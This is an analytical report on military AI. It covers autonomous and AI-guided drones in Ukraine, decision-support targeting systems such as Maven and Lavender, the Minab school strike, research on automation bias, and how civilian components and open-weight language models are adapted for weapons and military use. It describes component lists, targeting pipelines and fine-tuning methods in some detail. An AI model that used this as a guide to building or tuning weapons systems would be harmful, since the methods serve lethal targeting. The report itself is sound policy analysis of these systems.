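Drones with AI guidance are hard to count. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher, and estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance in at least half of their 2025 purchases, or about a million drones. By March 2026 one Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 modules that lock onto a target. This suggests AI guidance had spread well beyond the first order, but it doesn't show that Ukraine reached a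 million. There is no comparable public figure for Russia.

### How much terminal guidance improves hit rates

The most widely repeated figure, from Bondar's study, is that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It comes from CSIS interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers, not from a trial. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were correct, though some of them sell the equipment. The study does not define success precisely, and it is unclear whether the higher rate includes drones that crashed or lost their link before the pilot could lock onto a target.

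The gain from terminal guidance also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap, video-piloted drones typically succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. A rise to 70–80% with terminal guidance would multiply a skilled pilot's success rate by 1.4 to 2.7, and could multiply a novice's by more than five. Terminal guidance may therefore be most valuable to an army short of good pilots, especially since soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less.

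CSIS adds that one or two guided drones can often achieve what would take eight or nine ordinary ones. This follows from the hit rates, so it isn't independent evidence for them. If each drone has a 12% chance of success, an army needs about eight drones per hit on average (1 / 0.12). At 75%, it needs about 1.3.

Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily its weakest part, so a hit may achieve less than expected. CSIS lists makers' claims that one system can engage vehicles travelling at up to 64 km/h and another at up to 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported in September that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

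The American-made Bumblebee drone's reported direct-hit rate, also from 2025, is above 70%, close to Bondar's range. Reports from 2026 mostly give the number of targets destroyed but not the number of drones that missed, so they can't be used to check the earlier rates. It seems safe to conclude that terminal guidance helps considerably against jamming and poor piloting, but the size of the improvement is still an informed estimate.

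### Strikes without human target selection

In June 2026 a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry told New Scientist about a test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers, and describes the mission as a one-off. The drones reportedly sent back no video, so someone must have established the deaths by other means. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the test as unconfirmed two months after the New Scientist account. If the account is accurate, the test is a clear case of an autonomous weapon killing people, because the operators chose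 only the area.

There is more physical evidence about the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drones recovered in the city, a cheap type called Molniya, had small Nvidia computers but no antennas. Officials said the computer in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain pictures it used for navigation and the code listing its targets, such as propane tanks. Meduza adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

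The missing antennas rule out a pilot steering by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The terrain pictures explain only how the drone navigated. The claim that it chose a target depends mainly on the code, which Ukrainian officials have described but outsiders have not publicly examined. New York Times reporters saw two other recovered drones and photographed their computers, which Nvidia identified as its Jetson Orin model. Meduza notes that the newspaper did not publish pictures of the fatal drone's wreckage.

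Even by the Ukrainian account, people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and the software chose only what to hit there. The drone hit a wall first, so the software did not select the three people who were killed. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. That description is fair if the investigators are right about the code, which no independent body has confirmed. As of early December 2026, no strike in Ukraine has been independently confirmed to have happened without a human selecting the final target.

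Ukraine says that Russia has tested these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing its own self-targeting systems in Crimea, where no deaths from them are known. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on the battlefield within a few years. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

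### Who is buying

The United States made its first large attempt to buy such weapons in bulk in August 2023, when the Pentagon launched Replicator. The programme was to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in the air and at sea by August 2025. According to press reports at the time, it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline because some drones were unreliable or slow to build, and because it was hard to find software that could control different makes together. The Pentagon passed the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

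On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a much larger reorganisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and is to both buy and use drones. Each of the armed services will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

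The command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, but a new combatant command needs legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable that the team's leaders issued on 30 November. They plan to consult Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not act, they wrote, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has. The timetable sets no target for the number of drones, so meeting it would not by itself show that the United States had solved Replicator's production problems.

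Other countries are harder to compare, because governments tend to announce drones and seldom disclose which functions run without an operator.

| Country | Documented | Alleged, planned or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Molniya drones with cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas | Tests since May 2026 in which drones choose the final target |
| Ukraine | Purchase of 10,000 AI-guided drones, begun in 2024 | AI guidance in half of 2025 purchases; self-targeting tests in Crimea |
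| Israel | Harpy, sold to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, among others | How far operators controlled a drone swarm over Gaza in May 2021 |
| Turkey | Kargu-2, with manual and autonomous modes according to the UN panel | Whether it has ever chosen a target in combat |
| China | Harpy, bought from Israel in the 1990s | A US claim in 2019 that Chinese firms were selling drones capable of lethal strikes by themselves |

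### The cost argument for mass

Drones are responsible for up to 70–80% of casualties in the war, according to commanders cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, which contrasts a $500 drone with the $5 million rocket launcher it can destroy. Advocates of mass conclude that an army should buy very many cheap weapons and accept heavy losses. Their argument can be put as a formula:

cost per hit = (price of drone + price of guidance) / hit rate

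A $500 drone with no guidance module and a hit rate of 12.5% costs $4,000 per hit. Adding a $100 module that raises the hit rate to 75% cuts this to $800. Both figures are less than a thousandth of the price of a $5 million launcher, so the exchange favours the attacker even without autonomy. The module would be worth buying even if Bondar's figures were far too high, because it adds a fifth to the drone's price and so pays for itself once the hit rate rises by a fifth, for example from 40% to 48%.

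The total effect of such purchases is easy to exaggerate. If AI guidance made half of a fleet of two million drones three or four times as likely to hit, and the rest stayed the same, the fleet would score 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. Breaking Defense, by contrast, calculated that a million such drones would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power".

The cost ratio can be even worse for defenders who rely on missiles. A Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million, while outside estimates for a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia first obtained from Iran, are usually between $20,000 and $50,000. Interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each, reverse the advantage, and guns can too. In July 2026 Ukraine announced the first confirmed shoot-down of an AI-guided Molniya, which jamming can't stop, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be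 jammed or detected* (2026).

Critics of the argument for mass reply that many drones never reach the target. Jammers can cut the link before the pilot has found anything to lock onto, and cameras work less well in fog, rain, snow and darkness. If half the guided drones in the example are lost this way, the hit rate falls from 75% to 37.5% and the cost per hit doubles to $1,600. The increase hardly matters for a rocket launcher but matters a great deal for an old lorry or an inflatable tank. The price of the drone also excludes the crews, the reconnaissance and the follow-up strikes on vehicles that a small charge has only damaged.

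Weather is a particular problem for large drone fleets because it affects every drone at once. Sending twice as many drones makes up for random losses, but it doesn't help in fog that none of their cameras can see through. Better sensors would help, though they raise the price and slow production. Ukraine ordered more than 200 V-BAT reconnaissance drones from the American company Shield AI after the aircraft showed it could work through heavy jamming, but the company could then build only 120 a year.

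## AI that proposes targets and the people who approve them

Decision support systems, which require a person to approve each target, have been used in far more attacks than autonomous weapons have. The United States used one in its 2026 war with Iran, in which it struck 13,000 targets in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). When a strike that used such a system hits the wrong place, the cause may be the software, an old record it passed on, or the people who approved the target.

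### From raw data to a ranked list

The system first gathers satellite and drone images, intercepted calls, radar tracks and written reports, which different agencies hold in different formats. It converts them to a common format and attaches a place and a time to each item, so that an analyst can see everything on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled in 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

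The software then has to work out which items concern the same person or place. A phone number, a name in an intercepted call and a car outside a house may all belong to one man. Engineers call this step entity resolution, and a mistake here affects every later step. If a fighter gives an old phone to a cousin, the cousin's calls and movements may go into the fighter's file.

The next step is to score each possible target. For places and vehicles, the score can come from an object detector like the ones in drones. For people, engineers can train a classifier on a list of known members of an armed group so that it learns which traits distinguish them from others. In a much simplified version, frequent contact with known members might be worth 50 points, using several phones in a year 30, and frequent changes of address 20. A fighter with all three traits would score 100, but so would a civilian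 who often calls a brother in the group, has replaced two lost phones and has fled from one flat to another since the war began. The score measures how closely someone resembles the people on the list, which is weak evidence of what that person has done.

Someone sets the score above which the software proposes a person or place as a target, and the software ranks the proposals by importance or urgency. A reviewer then sees a location, an image, a short summary and perhaps the score. Reviewers can question what is on the screen, but they can't easily notice a document that the software never retrieved.

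### Where language models fit in

Large language models are a recent addition to these systems. CSIS reports that in the American one, the Maven Smart System, they answer analysts' questions in plain language, search for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. The model in use when the Iran war began was Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises relevant documents. An unnamed official at the Pentagon's agency for satellite intelligence said that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither figure comes with a published method.

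Defense One (2026) describes Claude as one part of a much larger system, and says the impression from early reports that a chatbot was picking targets in Iran is "not quite the right way to understand Claude's role". A language model could still do damage when it summarises files. If a ten-page file contains one line about a new wall and a playground, and the summary omits it, the reviewer has no reason to open the file. The Pentagon has been replacing Claude with rival models since a dispute over contract terms, but the risk applies to any of them.

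### The Maven Smart System

The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and now has perhaps 80,000 users. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected its version to 179 data sources in 2024. In one program, a user can click on an object the software has boxed in yellow, compare the aircraft and missiles in range by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

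The best public evidence of Maven's effect comes from US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. Using it, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS argues that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. The exercises compared only output and staffing, so they do not establish this. The smaller cell also has far fewer people who might know that a building has changed hands.

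In Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, but an army that knew these figures had good reason to keep analysts checking the labels. The Pentagon's policy is that people vet and approve every target.

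### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed account of software that scores people appeared in April 2024 in the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender, which gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army allowed wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. Reviewers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

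If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the marked people were not militants. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million residents, so the software would have wrongly marked about one in 600 of them. That is a low false positive rate for a classifier, and it would have produced thousands of errors only because the army scored nearly everyone. The true number could be higher, because staff checked the sample against the army's own intelligence and so could not catch mistakes in that intelligence.

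Some of the errors the officers described came from the software. It marked police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Other harm came from human decisions, and perfectly accurate software would not have prevented it. According to the officers, the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant in the first weeks, and often bombed suspects in their family homes because they were easier to find there.

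The Israeli army denied the account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine every target independently. But in an earlier lecture at Tel Aviv University, in 2023, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described how the unit had used machine learning to find new members of armed groups from the traits of known ones. That is hard to reconcile with part of the army's reply. The lecture doesn't show how long reviewers spent on each name in Gaza, and the officers' testimony remains the main public evidence on that question.

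The army is more open about the Gospel, which proposes buildings instead of people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had gone from producing about 50 targets a year in Gaza to producing 100 a day with this system during the 2021 war. The army explained on its website that the Gospel gives an analyst a recommendation, and that the aim is for it to match the analyst's own identification completely. This is an odd aim for a review, which changes the result only when the analyst disagrees with the system.

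### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said Maven identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which according to CSIS is ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

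On the first morning, 28 February, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016.

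The error began with an out-of-date entry for the school in the Defense Intelligence Agency's database of thousands of possible targets. Each entry has an office responsible for updating it. At least one analyst had noticed the changes years earlier. Investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the relevant computer systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.

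People then missed several chances to catch the mistake. Albergotti explains that analysts normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources told CNN, in a report that KEYT carried, that the commanders did so for "expediency".

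Accounts of the software's role have changed since the spring. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry were describing a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) attributes that account to Bloomberg. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

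These accounts are compatible. AI did not create the false entry, and Maven may have recommended the site simply because the database listed it as military. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site was probably on a target list already. AI most plausibly contributed to the deaths by increasing the number of targets the United States could strike on the first day, though the public evidence can't confirm this. If the United States had been able to strike only 100 targets that day, it might not have reached a minor compound in Minab, or might have looked at it more carefully first.

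The US government has said little officially. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that the military was investigating and that "we never target civilians". The Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. They were still unreleased in late November. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack". According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission also rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. That finding is compatible with a faulty record, since a crew can deliberately aim at a building while mistaking it for something else.

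### The arithmetic of review

If a system proposes 1,000 targets, one reviewer needs about five and a half hours to review them all at 20 seconds each, or 83 hours at five minutes each.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. If reviewers catch half the errors and reject no correct targets, they approve 950 targets, of which 50 are wrong.

| Share of errors caught | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
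|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Half | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| Nine in ten | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |

In general, if a share e of the proposals is wrong and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, then

share of approved targets that are wrong = e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

A longer review helps only if the reviewer catches a larger share of the errors. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can notice that a name belongs to a woman or that the coordinates lie in the sea, but can't find a recent photograph of a building and compare it with an old one. A reviewer who spent five minutes rereading the same outdated entry would catch no more errors than in 20 seconds. Adding a second reviewer has the same limitation. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, 25 of every 100 wrong targets remain, but if both rely on the same faulty entry, they may miss all the errors that come from it.

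Five-minute reviews also need fewer people than they might seem to. Eighty-three hours of review is one eight-hour shift for about ten people. The 13,000 targets struck in the first month in Iran come to about 430 a day, which five reviewers could cover at five minutes each. A thorough check with new imagery and a lawyer might take four hours of staff time per target, which would require more than 200 people a day. That is a large team, but only about a tenth of the 2,000 people who staffed the Iraq cell in 2003.

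Better software makes errors harder for reviewers to catch, because people tend to miss what they rarely see. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images of luggage for weapons and tools. The volunteers missed 7% of them when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did. If a targeting system improves from 100 errors per thousand proposed targets to 10, its reviewers will probably let through a larger share of the errors that remain. The total number of wrong strikes should still fall, but armed forces shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch the same share of errors as before.

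### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave a first answer, in some versions received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the effects may differ in size among soldiers. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introductory course is not enough training for people who review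 AI-proposed targets.

In another 2024 experiment, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues deliberately gave people worthless advice. Participants in a simulated drone mission briefly saw images marked as enemy or ally and then had to recall which was which. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. The images were hard to remember, which would make anyone readier to take advice, but reviewers who have 20 seconds and a blurred picture are in a similar position.

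Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's bad advice. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had received AI training diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Those given some deliberately wrong suggestions scored about 73%, against 85% for those whose suggestions contained no planted errors. People also sometimes ignore a machine's good advice, which causes errors too. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people alone were better than the AI.

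Misplaced trust in automation can be deadly in combat, as the Patriot air defence system showed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry concluded that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers to be ready without realising that, in automatic mode, they would then fire. If so, the second shooting resulted mainly from confusion about what the system would do.

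The Pentagon's Defense Science Board pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very low false positive rate was dangerous. The US Navy uses a comparable system, Aegis, but with stricter rules about when it may fire automatically and more emphasis on the crew's judgement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn et al., Georgetown University, 2024) argues from this contrast that an organisation's training and doctrine influence automation bias as much as the equipment does. Two weapon systems are a small sample, and they face different threats, but the Patriot inquiries support the same conclusion.

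### What meaningful human control requires

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the standard that a reviewer should meet. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants in the UN talks now prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The paper rejects the older phrase because it assumes that people micromanage simple machines. It proposes instead that a commander set the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk, and then let the machine act, as commanders do with trusted subordinates. This suits a drone that has lost its radio link, but it fits target lists poorly, because the proposal names a particular building and a person can look at it before anyone fires.

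Reviewers need enough time for a check that could change their decision. The number of targets proposed to them should therefore depend on how many they can check, and the rest should wait in a queue. An unreviewed target should stay off the strike list by default. A shorter check may be reasonable for targets that can't wait, such as a missile launcher that is about to move, but a building that has stood for decades can wait for a full check.

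Reviewers also need information that did not come from the proposal. For a building, this means at least a recent image next to an older one, the date someone last verified the entry, and a search of public sources. Albergotti reports that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the Minab school. For a person, reviewers should see the evidence that the phone still belongs to the suspect and the traits behind the score, because they cannot check a score of 92 by itself.

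Training should teach reviewers how often the system is wrong where they will use it and what its typical mistakes look like. Armed forces could also test reviewers the way airports test security screeners. Airport software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. If a reviewer approves 999 of 1,000 proposals, either the software is excellent or the review is a formality. Planting ten false proposals among them would show whether the reviewer is checking, provided the system removes the false ones before anyone can act on them.

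Finally, a reviewer must be able to refuse. The officers who described Lavender spoke of constant pressure to produce more targets, and a reviewer with a quota can't reject many. Junior staff need to be able to stop a strike without harming their careers, and anyone who overrides a warning should have to give a reason under their own name. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says the warnings in Iran were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Commanders had the information and the power to refuse, and approved the strikes anyway. Giving reviewers more authority would not have helped there unless they could also hold up strikes their own commanders wanted.

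### Errors without AI, and how machines could reduce them

People have made the same kinds of mistake without any AI. In 1999 American bombers destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old address. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing, and they might not have fired if they had trusted the system more.

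In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, describes a smaller case from Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos gave the order to fire, and the platoon wounded two people on its own side. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants a person to make the decision.

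There is a good case for using AI in this way. Comparing thousands of pairs of satellite images for new walls or playgrounds is tedious for people and well suited to computer vision. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the analysts' mistake at Minab, because it can take in far more information. That is plausible for a system whose task is to look for signs of civilian use, but Maven's main task was to find and rank targets. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

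A more accurate system can still cause more harm if it increases the number of attacks. Suppose a force without AI attacks 100 places a day and gets 4% wrong, while a force with AI attacks 1,000 and gets 2% wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong strikes rises from four a day to 20. Whether the 16 additional wrong strikes are justified depends on what the 900 additional attacks achieve. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that American leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

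Speed has military value in the first hours of a war, when the enemy is preparing to fire back. Two people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that it had reduced Iran's ability to counterstrike. That argument applies to launchers and aircraft, which can move or fire within minutes, but hardly to a building that had been in an American database for years. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

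## How civilian parts, software and models end up in weapons

The software that helped the United States choose targets in Iran came from Palantir and Anthropic, companies with many civilian customers. Small attack drones depend even more on the civilian market, including for their motors and modems.

### A small attack drone, part by part

The Russian V2U is a winged drone 1.2 metres across that carries up to 3.5 kilograms and flies for up to an hour. Ukraine's military intelligence service, which says the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, examined its parts in 2025 and published a list of them. Most were Chinese, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, and the motor came from the Shanghai company Dualsky Models. Hubina (2025) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that the modem worked with a SIM card from a Ukrainian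 mobile operator, so the drone could use Ukraine's phone network.

| Function | What the V2U contained | Typical civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Small fixed wing | Model aircraft, mapping drones |
| Motor and speed controller | Dualsky and T-MOTOR parts | Model aircraft, camera drones |
| Flight controller | Not named in the published accounts | Hobby and survey drones |
| Camera | Sony light sensor | Phones, security cameras |
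| Processor | Nvidia Jetson Orin in a Chinese Leetop minicomputer | Robots, factory inspection |
| Detector | Not named in the published accounts | Traffic counting, driver assistance |
| Radio | 4G modem and router | Internet access in vehicles and at remote sites |

A flight controller keeps an aircraft level and on course by adjusting its motors and control surfaces. Hobbyists wrote good software for this, and the best-known program, ArduPilot, is free. Its co-creator Chris Anderson has called hobby drones "the peace dividend of the smartphone wars", because competition among phone makers had made sensors, cameras and batteries cheap. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot in Operation Spiderweb, in which more than 100 small drones flew out of containers on lorries and attacked bombers at Russian airbases. The software set flight paths and managed navigation, according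 to It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*. "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," Anderson commented, quoted in 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Ukraine said it had destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. American officials put the number at about 20, with roughly half of those beyond repair.

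Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer the size of a bank card that costs a few hundred dollars, has turned up in several Russian weapons besides the V2U and the Molniya. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that Ukrainian specialists found one beside an infrared camera in a new version of the Shahed. In August 2026 they reported a Jetson in a cruise missile, the S-71 Monokhrom. Nvidia told Kramer that it sells the Orin to students, developers and start-ups, and does not sell it in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely. As with the Molniya, the computer alone doesn't prove that a weapon chose its own target. Ukrainian intelligence said only that the part in the missile "may indicate" AI, according to *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (ArmyInform, 2026).

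It is unclear whether the V2U or the Molniya carries a publicly available detector, but engineers would have little reason to build one from scratch. The YOLO detectors, some of which Liezenga and colleagues tested on military footage, began as a university project. Anyone can download a version and retrain it on new images. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund the work of YOLO's original creator, Joseph Redmon, so the armed forces were involved in YOLO from early on. Redmon gave up computer vision research in 2020, citing its military applications and the threat to privacy. Weapon makers can also generate training images they lack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, told Kramer that the Molniya in the Zaporizhzhia attack had learned its targets "in virtual reality", which probably means from computer-generated scenes.

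The civilian market does not supply the explosive charge, the fuse with its safety mechanism, or the data about what to attack. Some units also need radios built to resist jamming. The list is short because flying, seeing and computing are much the same tasks in a weapon as in a survey drone. An attack drone also has to work for only an hour, so it does not need the expensive electronics that armed forces buy to survive decades of vibration and salt water.

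Larger weapons need more specialised equipment. The Monokhrom uses the same camera as a Russian attack drone, but it also contains components of a seeker that homes in on air-defence radars. Such a seeker has no obvious civilian buyers, although some of the chips inside it may.

### How a general model becomes a military one

Armed forces can adapt large language models in a similar way, by adding a little military material to a civilian product. They often start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a team from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on American military manuals.

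The team first collected 8,119 public documents and removed duplicates and low-quality passages, which left about 107 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained the model to predict the next token in this text, as in its original training. Next, they used other models to turn passages from the manuals and ten years of defence news into 255,000 questions with answers, and trained the model to respond in that form. Finally, they trained it to prefer the better answer in about 19,000 pairs, each containing a good answer and a subtly flawed one. At each stage the team mixed in general material, because a model trained only on manuals tends to lose its ordinary abilities.

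Alibaba has said that it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. The military text therefore came to roughly one part in 340,000.

An American company, EdgeRunner AI, adapted OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b using 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. The company wanted a model small enough to run on a soldier's laptop, because an enemy can destroy a data centre or its network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compared the adapted model with GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The smaller model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two, including the combat medic questions at the highest level of effort. There was no significant difference in the other seven.

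The paper calls this parity, which overstates the result. One set had only 142 questions, and at medium effort the small model made 39% more errors on it than GPT-5, yet this counted as a tie. The other three sets came from an adapted version of the software that generated the small model's training data. This may have favoured that model, although army officers checked the questions. The experiment shows that a small adapted model can answer many questions about doctrine without a network, but not that soldiers can rely on the answers in combat.

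The Korean and American teams both relied heavily on published material. Armed forces have better data that they do not publish. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, found a Chinese patent application from December 2024 in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on intercepted signals, satellite imagery and reports from human sources.

### Open models in China's armed forces

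By 2024, six Chinese researchers had used Llama 2 13B, a model from the US company Meta, to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions (Reuters, in Taipei Times, 2024). They came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They found that ChatBIT outperformed some other models, but that does not establish that the PLA ever put it into service.

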